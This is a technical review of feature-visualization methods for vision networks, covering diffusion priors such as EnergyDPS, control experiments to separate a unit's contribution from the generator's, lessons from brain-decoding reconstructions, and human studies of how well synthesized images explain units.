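The samples don't follow the formula exactly, because exact sampling would require knowing how the tilt changes the probabilities at every noise level. One could train an additional network to predict this, but each combination of feature and β would need its own. Zhou and colleagues checked their shortcut on a two-dimensional toy distribution, where the noisy versions of the prior have a known formula, but they have no such check for photographs.

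Their implementation also turns off guidance when the activation exceeds a preset cap. This keeps extreme values from dominating, but it also changes the target. With a cap of 3 in the example above, the dog and the grating would get the same boost, and the grating's share would not exceed 0.17% however large β was. They set the cap relative to an activation level taken from the top four ImageNet photographs for the feature, so a pattern that activates the feature far more than any photograph does would get little or no extra weight.

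### EnergyDPS on DINOv3 features

The main experiment used 100 random SAE features from layer 20 of a convolutional version of DINOv3. Zhou and colleagues tuned each method to reach similar activations and then scored the pictures with QualiCLIP and NRQM, two automatic measures of image quality that don't need a reference image. Higher scores are better on both.

| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Seconds per image |
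|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 | 48 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 | 217 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 | 96 |

EnergyDPS clearly leads on QualiCLIP but is practically tied with DiffExplainer on NRQM. Its QualiCLIP lead over MACO is 0.27 at layer 5, 0.16 at layer 20 and only 0.001 at layer 25, though it still scores much better than MACO on NRQM at that layer. People who saw the pictures without knowing which method made them also found those from EnergyDPS the most interpretable.

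The comparison with MACO is doubtful for another reason. According to the appendix, the baseline optimizes pixels directly and its name stands for "masked augmentation-consistency optimization". If the description is accurate, the baseline lacks the fixed magnitudes that the published method is named after, and high-frequency artefacts in its pictures are to be expected. The description may be wrong, but until someone repeats the test with the published method, the comparison is weak evidence that EnergyDPS beats MACO.

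DEXTER did much worse than the other methods on one feature, which seems to respond to wing-like shapes. The best image Zhou and colleagues got from DEXTER had an activation of 1.4, while the others reached about 15. They blame the restriction to real words. This fits with the result for DiffExplainer, which also uses a text-to-image model but allows soft prompts, and which reached 16.5 on the same feature. But this is one feature in one run, and DEXTER's search is known to be unstable without its second objective, so the optimization may have failed even though a suitable sentence exists.

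DiffExplainer reached the required activation, but its pictures often showed something different from the top examples and from the other two methods' pictures. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a semantic mismatch, but the network responded to these pictures about as strongly as to the others. They may show something that the feature does respond to but that rarely occurs in photographs, like the grating in the example. Agreement with the top examples shows that a picture is typical of photographs that activate the feature, but those photographs show only part of what the feature responds to.

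The times are for one H100 GPU. DiffExplainer also needs the most memory, 26.5 gigabytes compared with 14.6 for EnergyDPS. Searching ImageNet for top examples took 4,252 seconds per feature, but this figure greatly overstates the time needed per feature, because a single pass over the dataset can record the top examples for every feature. Carnemolla and colleagues report that DEXTER's search takes about ten minutes per class, after which generating 100 images and a written report takes about 15 seconds.

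These results come from a convolutional network, so they don't directly show that EnergyDPS works on a ViT. The method only needs gradients, so it should run on a ViT without changes, but whether a ViT's gradient steers the diffusion model equally well is an open question.

### What happens when the prior changes

Adding an objective to EnergyDPS that rewarded agreement with a caption drastically changed the pictures, even though the feature was equally active. Zhou and colleagues got the same result when they instead rewarded closeness to a fixed photograph. The stronger the reward, the more the samples resembled that photograph, regardless of what the feature responded to.

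They present this as a reason not to mix external objectives into the study of internal features. The result is also a problem for their own method. With an additional objective f of weight η, the target becomes

> p(x) · exp(βs(x) + ηf(x)) = [p(x) · exp(ηf(x))] · exp(βs(x))

up to a constant. The term in square brackets is just a different prior. The experiment therefore shows that one can replace most of a picture's content by changing the prior while the feature stays equally active. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet is one choice of prior among many, and the activation alone can't show how much of the picture it supplied.

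Zhou and colleagues also replaced the prior with a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. QualiCLIP fell from 0.579 to 0.479, while NRQM hardly changed (6.78 against 6.74). They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanations. That is surely right, but the two scores are poor evidence for it because both measure naturalness. A sharp, well-lit face would score well even if the feature being visualized detects candles. The scores don't measure how much face content the pictures contain, and the comparison omits the activations reached with the face model. Running a face detector on both sets of pictures would be more informative.

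Another experiment shows that the unit does have a large influence. For a feature that seems to respond to heart shapes, the researchers generated 2,000 images without guidance. They then measured how far the guided images were from these using KID, a distance between two sets of images.

| Images | Average activation | KID from unguided images |
|---|---|---|
| A second unguided set | 0.001 | 0.32 |
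| Weak guidance | 6.17 | 29.7 |
| Medium guidance | 10.28 | 49.5 |
| Strong guidance | 16.17 | 64.7 |

Guidance changes the images far more than chance does, so EnergyDPS doesn't just return what the diffusion model would generate without guidance. But KID only compares whole sets of images, so it doesn't separate the parts that raised the activation from the background that came with them.

### Hand-made priors have preferences too

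Fel and colleagues reject learned priors because one can't separate the generator's contribution from the network's. They consider methods based on penalties or random transformations faithful because these methods depend only on the network under study. Zhou and colleagues answer that a penalty is also a prior, so a smooth picture may reflect the penalty rather than the unit.

Their other objection is to mode-seeking, the search for a peak instead of a typical image, and an example shows how severe the problem can be. Take the Gaussian prior that corresponds to a squared-norm penalty, for an image with 150,528 pixel values. Its most probable image is blank, but typical draws have a norm of about √150,528 ≈ 388, if each value has a standard deviation of 1. The chance of drawing an image with less than half this norm is at most

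> exp(−9 · 150,528 / 64) = exp(−21,168)

which is zero for all practical purposes. An optimizer that looks for the peak of prior times response may therefore return an extreme image that says little about the images that normally activate the unit.

A sampler that prefers natural images is useful for learning what the unit responds to in practice, but it could miss the extreme images that drive the unit hardest. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking explanations over unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

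A generative prior's influence is also harder for a viewer to recognize than a hand-designed prior's. Too much smoothing causes blur, and random crops tend to cause repetition, but what a diffusion model adds looks like a plausible lawn or face. Nobody can read the model's biases from a formula, so the only way to find them is to compare images made with different priors.

### A prior in the starting image

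A generator can influence a visualization even when it does not appear in the objective. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* visualizes features inside Stable Diffusion by ordinary gradient ascent on the model's compressed image code instead of on pixels. Stable Diffusion also generates the starting image, while the method steers it by adding a multiple of the chosen feature's direction to the model's activations. The method then optimizes the image for 100 steps.

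Without this starting image, every run in the tuning experiments produced high-frequency noise, even with smoothing and random transformations. The objective was the same, so the starting image determined whether the optimizer reached a readable result.

For one SAE feature, the finished pictures at two denoising stages clearly showed a human figure, as did the feature's top examples. Steering had mostly produced uniform grey-blue images, so the figure probably came from the optimization. A third stage produced plain images that resembled the starting image, and the activation reached only 1.8, compared with 6.7 at the best stage. A viewer who saw only the finished picture from this stage might have mistaken it for the feature's preferred pattern.

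Steering also risks circularity, because it shows what a feature makes the model generate, which may not be what activates the feature. If an optimizer starts from such an image and settles at the nearest peak, the result may mix the two. Saving the starting image and comparing it with the result is an easy precaution for any method that doesn't start from noise.

### Details that the features leave open

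Medical imaging has the same problem in a more serious form. A scanner records incomplete measurements and a trained network fills in the rest, so the image can look good and still be wrong. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of accelerated brain scans in which image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated scans had new artefacts, some of which could be mistaken for signs of disease.

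Iagaru and colleagues' theory concerns recovering an image x from a measurement y = f(x) + e, where f is continuous and the error e is smaller than some ε. In feature inversion, f is the vision network up to the chosen layer and y is the recorded activations. The researchers tested the theory on brain scans, satellite images and handwritten digits, not on vision networks, but a layer of a ViT is also a continuous function.

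Suppose a reconstruction x′ is realistic and also reproduces the measurement to within ε. Both f(x) and f(x′) then lie within ε of y, so they differ by less than 2ε. A false detail can therefore appear in x′ only if it barely changes the activations. If ε is 0.5, the reconstruction can show snow instead of grass if that changes the activations by 0.8, but it can't add a second dog if that changes them by 3.

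The size of a false detail also can't exceed the largest distance between two realistic images that could both have produced the same measurement. This distance, called the worst-case kernel size, depends on f and on the set of realistic images, not on the reconstruction method. One could estimate it for a vision network by finding pairs of photographs with nearly identical activations and measuring how much the photographs differ. The distance should be large for the CLS token of DINOv2, which leaves pose and position largely open, and small for the patch tokens of an early layer.

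These limits hold only for a reconstruction whose activations match the measured ones. When the match is poor, a diffusion model can still produce a beautiful image, but its content could be anything. The final distance between the activations therefore matters more with a strong prior than with a weak one, because a failed search no longer looks like noise.

Some methods cannot avoid producing small false details. If two different photographs have the same activations, a method that always returns one sharp image for those activations must be wrong about at least one of the photographs. Iagaru and colleagues prove a general version of this for any method whose output changes too little when the measurement changes, and for any method that matches the measurement but produces nearly the same image every time.

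Feature visualization has no true image to recover, so it is not an inverse problem in this sense, but the same argument applies to the parts of the picture that could change without affecting the unit. Only one activation has to be high, so the generator determines nearly everything else. If a unit responds to wheels, for example, the generator still supplies the vehicle, the street and the weather.

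As in inversion, differences between samples indicate what is not essential, but similarities are weaker evidence of what is. Iagaru and colleagues warn that agreement between samples can give false confidence if the generator's own distribution is wrong. The face-trained diffusion model generates only faces, so a face in every sample is not evidence that a face is essential. The same problem could occur less obviously with a model trained on ImageNet, if it nearly always puts grass under a lawn mower.

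## Testing whether a visualization reflects the network

Control experiments can show whether a lawn in the pictures comes from the unit or from the generator, which more samples from the same generator can't do. These experiments change one thing at a time, such as the prior or the network's weights, and compare the pictures before and after. It makes sense to start with the test that takes the least work, because a picture that fails it isn't worth testing further.

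### Activation on the final image

One test is to save the finished picture as an ordinary image file, reload it, run it through the unmodified network and measure the unit's activation. This activation can be far below the value the optimizer reached, because most methods score crops or noisy copies of the picture, and clipping or a transparency map may change the pixels afterwards.

To interpret the number, we can compare it with the unit's activations on a few thousand photographs. For an inversion, we can compare the distance between the activations of the reconstruction and those of the original with the typical distance between the activations of two unrelated photographs.

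A picture must strongly activate a unit to show what excites it, but high activation isn't enough, since faint static can produce it too. Even when the picture is readable, the activation value alone doesn't show which part was responsible. If a picture of a dog on a lawn activates a unit at 16, one can replace the lawn with several other backgrounds and measure again. If the activation stays near 16, the lawn contributed little.

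The next step is to compare the picture with the natural images that activate the unit most. If both show wings, the connection between the unit and wings is not an artifact of the generator. If they differ, the picture may still correctly show a pattern that is rare in photographs. The natural images are also easier for people to use than synthetic ones, according to *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020).

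Zhou and colleagues warn that the cutoff for top examples is arbitrary, and that changing it slightly could make a feature appear to mean something else. But in their two-dimensional toy example, raising the average activation from 7 to 7.08 moved only 3.5% of the probability with a cutoff, compared with 1.9% for the tilted distribution. The problem is probably worse with only a few photographs per feature. Looking at photographs from several activation levels should mostly avoid this problem.

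### Several seeds

Repeating the optimization from ten random starting points shows which details vary. A detail that appears in only two of the ten pictures isn't needed for a high activation. Large differences between the pictures can also mean that the unit responds to several things, like the ResNet50 channel that responds to both burritos and the bodies of dogs.

Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence. Plug-In Inversion, for example, tends to centre the main content regardless of the seed.

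The test also requires keeping the pictures from every run. If each run has a 20% chance of producing a convincing picture by luck, at least one of five runs will do so with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%. Researchers can avoid this selection effect by fixing the number of runs in advance and showing all the pictures or a random selection.

### A different prior

One can also visualize the same unit with a different prior, adjusting the settings so that both sets of pictures reach similar activations. The swap to a diffusion model trained only on faces is an extreme case. Comparing priors with different weaknesses, such as a diffusion model and MACO, is more informative. If both produce wing-like shapes, the shapes are unlikely to come from the diffusion model's training on bird images, because MACO's average spectrum contains no information about birds.

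A prior in the starting image needs its own test. In the tuning experiments in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, one channel produced feathers and bird-like structures and another produced flowers, but either result could come from the steered starting image. One test would be to visualize the flower channel starting from the bird channel's image. If flowers replace the feathers, the flower channel must be responsible for them.

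Two diffusion models trained on similar photographs will share many biases. For example, both may generate dogs on lawns, so a lawn that appears under both priors may not reflect the network. Content that appears under only one prior is also ambiguous, because the other prior may be unable to generate it.

### A different network

A complementary test keeps the prior and changes the network, most simply by visualizing an unrelated unit with the same seeds. If a "wheel" unit and a "candle" unit both produce pictures of a street, the street comes from the prior or from something the two units share.

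A stricter version replaces the trained weights with random ones. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) mentions this as an existing check for attribution maps, which mark the pixels that matter for a prediction. For visualizations, one should first divide each unit's activation by its standard deviation over a set of photographs, because a random network's activations may be on a very different scale. Otherwise the guidance may have no effect only because the gradient is tiny.

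Random weights are a useful control for inversion as well, as Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, found for nine ImageNet CNNs. They took small patches of each convolutional layer's input and trained a linear decoder to reconstruct them from the layer's output. They then did the same with random weights in that layer. Their measure is

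> R² = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (variance of the patches)

so 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and the trained layer's R² minus the random layer's R² is the part that they attribute to learning. This difference varied between architectures. Recoverability depended more consistently on how much a layer compressed its input than on depth. Layers that didn't have to compress it had an R² close to 1 wherever they were in the network.

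A good reconstruction may therefore reflect a layer's width more than what the layer learned. The feed-forward step of a ViT expands each token to four times its width, so recovering the token from the expanded version would be unsurprising. This point about ViTs is extrapolated from a study of CNNs, which measured how well each layer preserves its own input rather than the original photograph.

A picture that changes when the weights change depends on the network, but it may still be misleading, since even static can depend on the weights. A better test is to use a network that is known to have learned a particular association. In *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), entrants had to find trojans, which are associations deliberately trained into a CNN. Two entrants, Tagade and Rumbelow, found that maximizing the class score tended to hide trojans behind the stronger natural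 features of the class. A picture can therefore show features the network really uses and still miss the most important association.

### Removing the signal

A stricter test is to replace the information that should determine the pictures and see whether they are still convincing. For an inversion, this means giving the method the activations of a different photograph and scoring the result against the original one. For a visualization, it means guiding the generator with a different unit and measuring the response of the intended target unit. The seeds and all other settings stay the same.

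Brain decoding research has a good example of why this matters. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two methods that reconstruct what a person is looking at from a brain scan. A "translator" uses the scan to predict image features, including CLIP features of a caption, and a diffusion model turns them into a picture.

One of the methods, by Takagi and Nishimoto, generated five pictures per scan and kept the one most similar to the image the person had seen. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this after shuffling the values of each voxel (a small volume of the brain) across the test images, so the scans contained no information about any particular image. The best of five pictures was still plausible, which shouldn't happen at all if the pictures depend on the scan. Shirakawa and colleagues present examples but no success rate, so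 it is unclear how often this happens.

The dataset has about 30,000 scans per person, but its captions form only about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis. The training and test images share these clusters, which made the test easier. When the researchers removed one cluster from the training data, the translator often failed to identify that cluster in every test. On another dataset, whose training and test categories didn't overlap, both methods turned simple geometric shapes into realistic but wrong pictures.

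The researchers also gave the generators the correct features of each image, which a perfect translator would produce. The resulting pictures had the right subject but looked different from the originals, so the generators couldn't have reproduced the images even with perfect brain data. This recovery check is easy to adapt to any inversion method that first translates a network's features into a generator's codes.

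### Output dimension collapse

The translators had a further problem, which Shirakawa and colleagues call output dimension collapse. Suppose a linear regression learns from n scans to predict image features, and y₁ to yₙ are the features of the training images. For a new scan, the prediction always has the form

> ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ

The new scan only determines the weights m. If the training features are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), every prediction has zero as its third entry. For an image whose true features are (0.2, 0.3, 0.9), the best possible prediction is (0.2, 0.3, 0). A generator can turn this into a sharp picture, which will look like a mixture of the training images.

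Clustered training images cause this, and so does having too few. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, point out that n training images can span at most n dimensions, however varied they are. They computed the best possible prediction from the image features, without brain data. With 1,200 training images, the error left in that prediction made up most of the error in the actual predictions. This unavoidable error grew as they reduced the number of images to 150, and the reconstructions got visibly worse.

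### The null-signal control

Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures from brain activity, propose a way to measure how much a score owes to the signal:

> Λ = (score with the real signal) − (score with a mismatched signal)

The mismatched signal comes from another trial, and the generator uses the same seeds for both signals. Dividing Λ by the real signal's margin above chance gives the fraction of that margin that depends on having the right signal. If the real signal scores 80%, the mismatched one scores 70% and chance is 50%, Λ is 10 points, or a third of the 30-point margin. The other 20 points remain when the signal is mismatched.

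The test is harder when the mismatched scan comes from the same category as the real one. If the real scan is of a giraffe and the mismatched one is of an airplane, a method that recovers only the category will pass. Such a method can also score highly when the score is how often a picture resembles its own target more than another test image. With ten equally common categories, a method that always gets the category right and guesses within it scores 95%.

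Zhang and colleagues describe the measure as a proposal that nobody has validated on independent data. In their exploratory look at ten imagery studies, only one fully reported a control of this kind, and five partially reported one.

### What carries over to vision networks

All of these results come from brain decoding, and some of the problems are specific to that field. Brain scans are noisy, and a translator has to learn from a limited number of them. Gradient-based visualization needs no translator because it uses the network itself, which gives the same activation every time for the same input. Output dimension collapse therefore doesn't apply to MACO or EnergyDPS, but it would apply to a linear regression trained to map a ViT's features to a generator's codes.

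A researcher who generates five pictures for a unit and publishes the one that best fits the top examples introduces the same selection effect as the brain-decoding study. The null-signal control also applies here, with another unit or another photograph as the mismatch. Choosing a unit with similar top examples, such as a second dog detector, makes the test harder.

The argument about realism carries over too. Shirakawa and colleagues write it as a conditional probability. Let T mean that a picture is true to its source and R that it looks realistic. Then

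> P(T | R) = P(R | T) · P(T) / P(R)

Suppose 10% of pictures accurately reflect the network, and all of those look realistic. If a weak generator makes only 2% of the inaccurate pictures look realistic, a realistic picture has an 85% chance of being accurate. If a diffusion model makes 95% of the inaccurate ones look realistic, that chance drops to about 10%, roughly the same as before anyone looked at the picture.

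A natural look isn't necessary either, since a faithful picture for a unit that responds most to gratings would look strange.

### Varying the guidance strength

If a generator has adjustable guidance, another test is to start with no guidance and increase it in small steps, using the same seeds and recording both the activation and the content. Anything already present with no guidance comes from the prior. The whole series is worth examining, since the strongest setting alone would have shown mainly the ball for Zhou and colleagues' tennis feature.

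Content that becomes more common with stronger guidance isn't necessarily something that the unit responds to. Suppose 10% of a generator's pictures contain a dog, and lawns appear in 80% of the pictures with a dog and 20% of those without. A unit responds only to dogs. Without guidance, lawns appear in

> 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%

of the pictures. If guidance raises the share of dogs to 90%, lawns appear in

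> 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

The lawns follow the guidance almost as closely as the dogs do, although the unit does not respond to the lawns. Replacing the lawn and measuring the activation again would show this.

### The path through the network

The checks so far cover the picture and the unit's response, but a picture can produce the right response while activating different intermediate units from those that photographs activate. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested for this in Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet). They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten pictures for each class score with the method from *Feature Visualization*. At every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations for these pictures and those for photographs of the same class.

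Two comparisons between photographs set the scale:

> path similarity = (r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_synthetic is the correlation between photographs and synthetic pictures of one class, r_same is the correlation between photographs of one class, and r_different is the correlation between photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means the network processes the synthetic pictures like real photographs of their class, and 0 means it processes them like photographs of other classes.

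The value stayed near 0 for the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Through most of the network, the activations for a photograph of a cat were no more similar to those for a synthetic cat than to those for a pizza. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The rise near the end is weaker evidence of similar processing than it appears, because the optimizer directly targets the last layer.

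One objection is that photographs of a class also share scenery, so a visualization that isolates what drives the class score would have a lower similarity even if it were right about the unit. This could explain a value of 0.6, but hardly one near 0 in the layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes photographs. They acknowledge that passing the check doesn't prove a visualization is right.

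They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations are misleading while its behaviour on photographs stays almost the same.

### Replies, and evidence from transformers

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) is a direct reply. Its method starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and solves

> maximize over x:  s(x) − λ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖

where Φ gives the activations at an earlier layer. Both images go through the same random crops. In a repeat of the path check on class scores, the resulting pictures resembled photographs of the class even more than those photographs resembled each other. With λ = 0, they moved towards the behaviour of ordinary visualizations. With a very large λ, similarity stayed high in early layers but fell in later ones.

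This shows that gradient ascent can produce pictures that follow natural paths. It is less clear that the pictures are better explanations, since the penalty directly rewards similar activations. In one example, raising the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph changed the image substantially. A viewer might conclude that the network had detected something bus-like about the iguana, although "school bus" was among the classes the photograph inhibited most. The researchers therefore add an attribution map to show which areas of the original photograph mattered.

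Tagade and Rumbelow's method in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* also aims at natural paths, using weak priors and random transformations.

All of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, and nobody seems to have published the path check for a large vision transformer. The closest result is from Zhang and McMillan, who optimized attribution maps so that adding the marked pixels to a blank reference image would raise the class score as quickly as possible. In two CNNs, they then disabled the channels that had supported the prediction for the intact photograph. The maps kept about 80% of their score, so most of it came through other channels. In a small transformer, DeiT-Small, the optimized maps produced the target class even from an all-black image, and the attention patterns differed from those for the photograph.

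Optimizing an attribution map can only reveal or hide parts of an image, while optimizing a visualization can change every pixel. If the more limited optimization finds unusual paths through a transformer, visualization probably does too. One could test this by applying the same intervention to a visualization, disabling the channels or tokens that support the unit's response to photographs. If the synthetic picture still activates the unit strongly, it does so through other channels or tokens.

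### What a maximum leaves open

Even with a perfect optimizer, most of a unit's behaviour would remain unknown. For example, two units might each take a single number between 0 and 1 as input. Unit A outputs 0 for inputs up to 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. Unit B rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. Both have a minimum at input 0 and a maximum at input 1, so a researcher who knows only these two points can't tell the units apart, even though A outputs 0 and B outputs 1 when the input is 0.5.

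Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same problem exists for neural networks in general. For every network that a user might have in mind, there is another with the same maximum and minimum for which the user's predictions fail badly. Knowing that the function is monotonic or convex doesn't guarantee that the user can predict whether a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

This is a worst-case result, and the paper does not establish how often ordinary training produces such networks. People do predict activations from synthetic images better than chance, which the theorem allows for particular networks. But the theorem rules out a guarantee based on the picture alone, which is a good reason to also use top examples and several activation levels.

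### Interpreting the outcomes

Several of these results have more than one explanation, so a failed check often calls for another test before one discards the picture.

| Outcome | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The final image activates the unit less than many ordinary photographs do | The optimization failed, or processing changed the image | Fix this before interpreting the content |
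| The activation is high, but the picture looks like static | The network responds to this pattern, which may have little to do with photographs | Try a different prior and the path check |
| The content differs between seeds | The details aren't needed, or the unit responds to several things | Group the pictures and compare them with top examples |
| Content disappears under a second prior at equal activation | The first prior supplied it, or the second can't draw it | Remove the content from the first picture and measure again |
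| An unrelated unit or a random network gives the same content | The prior or the architecture supplied it | Don't attribute it to the unit |
| A mismatched signal scores almost as well as the real one | The score mostly reflects the prior or a broad category | Report the difference between the two scores |
| Content grows with guidance, but removing it hardly changes the activation | It usually accompanies what the unit responds to | Look for the part whose removal lowers the activation |
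| Intermediate activations differ from those for photographs | The picture excites the unit by an unusual path | Don't use it to explain the response to photographs |
| The picture passes every check | It probably shows one thing that the unit responds to | Use it to predict activations on new photographs |

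## Measuring whether the images help people

The most direct test of whether a visualization helps people is whether they can use it to predict a unit's activations on new photographs. Few studies include this test because it requires many participants. Most papers report automatic scores or people's ratings of how clear the images look, and both tend to favour methods with a strong prior.

### What the automatic measures reward

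A method that ignored the network and returned a random photograph of the target class would reveal nothing about the network, but it would do well on all the usual measures. Its FID would be close to the best possible value and its plausibility score would be good, because its photographs would differ from the reference photographs only by chance. The target network and other classifiers, including CLIP, would recognize most of its images. MACO's images for ViT-L/16, most of which the network and CLIP both misclassified, would score worse.

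| Measure | What raises the score | What it can penalize or miss |
|---|---|---|
| FID and plausibility | Closeness to real photographs | An unnatural pattern that the unit prefers |
| Transferability and CLIP recognition | Content that other networks also link to the class | A cue that only the target network uses |
| The target network's own accuracy | A higher score for the intended class than for any other | Whether a person can see anything in the picture |

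Methods with a strong prior have the same advantage as the random photographs. Fel and colleagues left methods with learned priors out of their comparison because they would "inevitably" get better FID and plausibility scores.

The same applies to the network's own accuracy, even though it depends on the network under study. Images of static can score 100%, and a generator that draws a decent goldfish will usually activate the "goldfish" output without any guidance from the network. In the DEXTER experiments, the class name alone was usually enough when the classifier relied on core features of the object.

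Image-quality scores are even less informative about the unit. EnergyDPS beat the MACO baseline of Zhou and colleagues on both quality measures even when the diffusion model was trained only on faces.

The automatic measures are more useful for comparing methods with similar priors. If two methods both rely on augmentations, and other classifiers recognize twice as many images from one of them, that method probably produces less adversarial noise.

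### Why FID values from different papers aren't comparable

To compute the FID, one runs two sets of images through a feature extractor, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers. If m is the mean of these lists and C their covariance matrix,

> FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Both terms of the FID grow with the square of the features' scale, so an extractor whose features are ten times as large gives an FID 100 times as high for the same images.

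Görgün and colleagues computed the FID of the same images with two extractors. The table shows two of the convolutional networks they visualized.

| Network visualized | Method | FID, network's own features | FID, ResNet50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | MACO | 1.80 | 418.60 |
| | Fourier | 1.63 | 409.89 |
| ConvNeXt-base | MACO | 62.55 | 369.64 |
| | Fourier | 59.60 | 453.91 |

An FID of 1.80 would normally count as excellent, but CLIP recognizes only 9% of these DenseNet121 images. Rescaling the values wouldn't fix this, because changing the feature extractor can also reverse the ranking of methods. For ConvNeXt-base, the Fourier method scores better with the network's own features, while MACO scores better with ResNet50's. The same happened for ViT-L/32.

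MACO has an FID of 242 for a ViT in the paper by Fel and colleagues and 372 for ViT-L/16 in the VITAL paper, but the two papers computed FID differently, so these scores don't show that MACO did better on the first network. The first score comes from Inception v3 features and 500 images, cropped from 512 to 299 pixels. The second comes from ResNet50 features and 3,000 images of 224 pixels. Plausibility scores are also hard to compare between networks, even within one paper, because they measure distances in the layers of whichever network is under study.

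### Predicting which photograph a unit prefers

In a prediction task, participants look at pictures of what a unit responds to and then guess how it will respond to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues used this task to study channels in the inner layers of GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it as little as possible, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more. The reference images were either photographs or pictures made with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

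In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesized images and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, so the synthesized images were informative, but they led to more than twice as many errors as photographs did. Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more confident in their correct answers. Picking units that earlier researchers had singled out as interpretable made no significant difference.

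A second experiment, with 23 people, found that experts did no better than lay people. It also tested showing people only one reference image, as many papers do when they present a unit. Accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and 65% with a synthesized image.

The task favors photographs over synthesized images as explanations. The two query images are photographs with extreme activations, so the correct one often looks like the top examples, and a participant can match them by general appearance without knowing what the unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the gap may also arise because GoogLeNet processes synthesized images differently from photographs through most of its layers. Still, Borowski and colleagues have a good reason for using photographs as queries, because people usually want to understand how a network responds to natural images.

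In a 2021 follow-up, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues made this kind of matching harder. The two queries were copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and participants chose the copy that activates the unit more. According to *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), the two early studies found that synthesized images help people, but no more than top examples do.

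The 2023 study used the first task again, on nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants and 130,000 responses. Photographs helped more than synthesized images for every network on which the researchers compared them. Synthesized images for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were much more helpful than those for the ordinary ResNet-50, but still less helpful than photographs. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for all nine networks and dropped sharply when the queries had less extreme activations.

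Participants saw only photographs for the two ViT-Base models in the study, because Zimmermann and colleagues knew of no generally accepted way to visualize ViTs and thought one step in Ghiasi and colleagues' procedure was hard to justify. The advantage of top examples over synthesized images is well established for convolutional networks and an older visualization method, but these studies didn't test it on transformers.

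### MACO and the occlusion task

Fel and colleagues used the task with covered photographs to test MACO on VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. One group of participants saw Fourier visualizations, one saw MACO's pictures with the transparency map, one saw them without it, and a control group saw no visualizations. The units were the outputs for 19 classes, such as "peacock" and "broccoli". The analysis covers 174 people with 57 trials each, after the researchers excluded 17 others who did significantly worse than chance.

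A pilot with 42 people had revealed a problem with the original task. One square covers the area that matters most for the unit's activation, and the other is placed where it leaves the activation highest. The second square often landed on the background, which made the answer obvious. Even people who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time. For the main study, Fel and colleagues moved the second square to another object or another part of the same object.

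They report the results as differences in log-odds. The odds are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones.

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without the map, against no visualizations | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| MACO with the map, against no visualizations | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| MACO without the map, against Fourier | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| MACO with the map, against Fourier | 0.43 | 1.5 |

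If someone is right 60% of the time without visualizations, multiplying their odds of being right by 2.5 would raise this to 79%. Results with the Fourier method didn't differ significantly from results without visualizations. The transparency map didn't make a significant difference either, though the estimates are slightly better for the pictures without it.

The ViT was significantly harder to predict than the other two networks. This result averages over all four groups, including the people who saw no visualizations, so the ViT's queries may have been harder. It is also unclear how much MACO helped with the ViT. The final statistical model assumes the same benefit for all three networks, although a model that let the benefit vary fitted the data almost as well.

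The bigger limitation is that participants only needed to recognize the class. Someone who sees broccoli in the visualizations will choose the copy where the broccoli is visible, and a photograph of broccoli or just the word would have worked too. The study is good evidence that MACO's pictures are more useful than Fourier ones, but no group saw photographs, so it doesn't compare MACO's pictures with top examples.

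### Ratings of clarity and resemblance

Other studies measure whether people recognize something in the pictures, without asking them to predict the network's behaviour. The main study by Görgün and colleagues had 58 volunteers and three tasks of this kind:

1. Given a class name, rate how well a picture reflects it.
2. Given image crops that strongly activate an inner neuron, rate how well a picture matches them.
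3. Given only a picture, describe it in a few words.

VITAL clearly did best on all three tasks. The third is the most convincing because participants had no hint about the answer. The median similarity between their descriptions and the hidden class name, measured with a text encoder, was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. But the random photographs from the thought experiment would do even better.

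The second task is close to circular. VITAL creates an image for an inner neuron by matching the statistics of the crops that activate the neuron most, and participants then rated how much the image resembled such crops.

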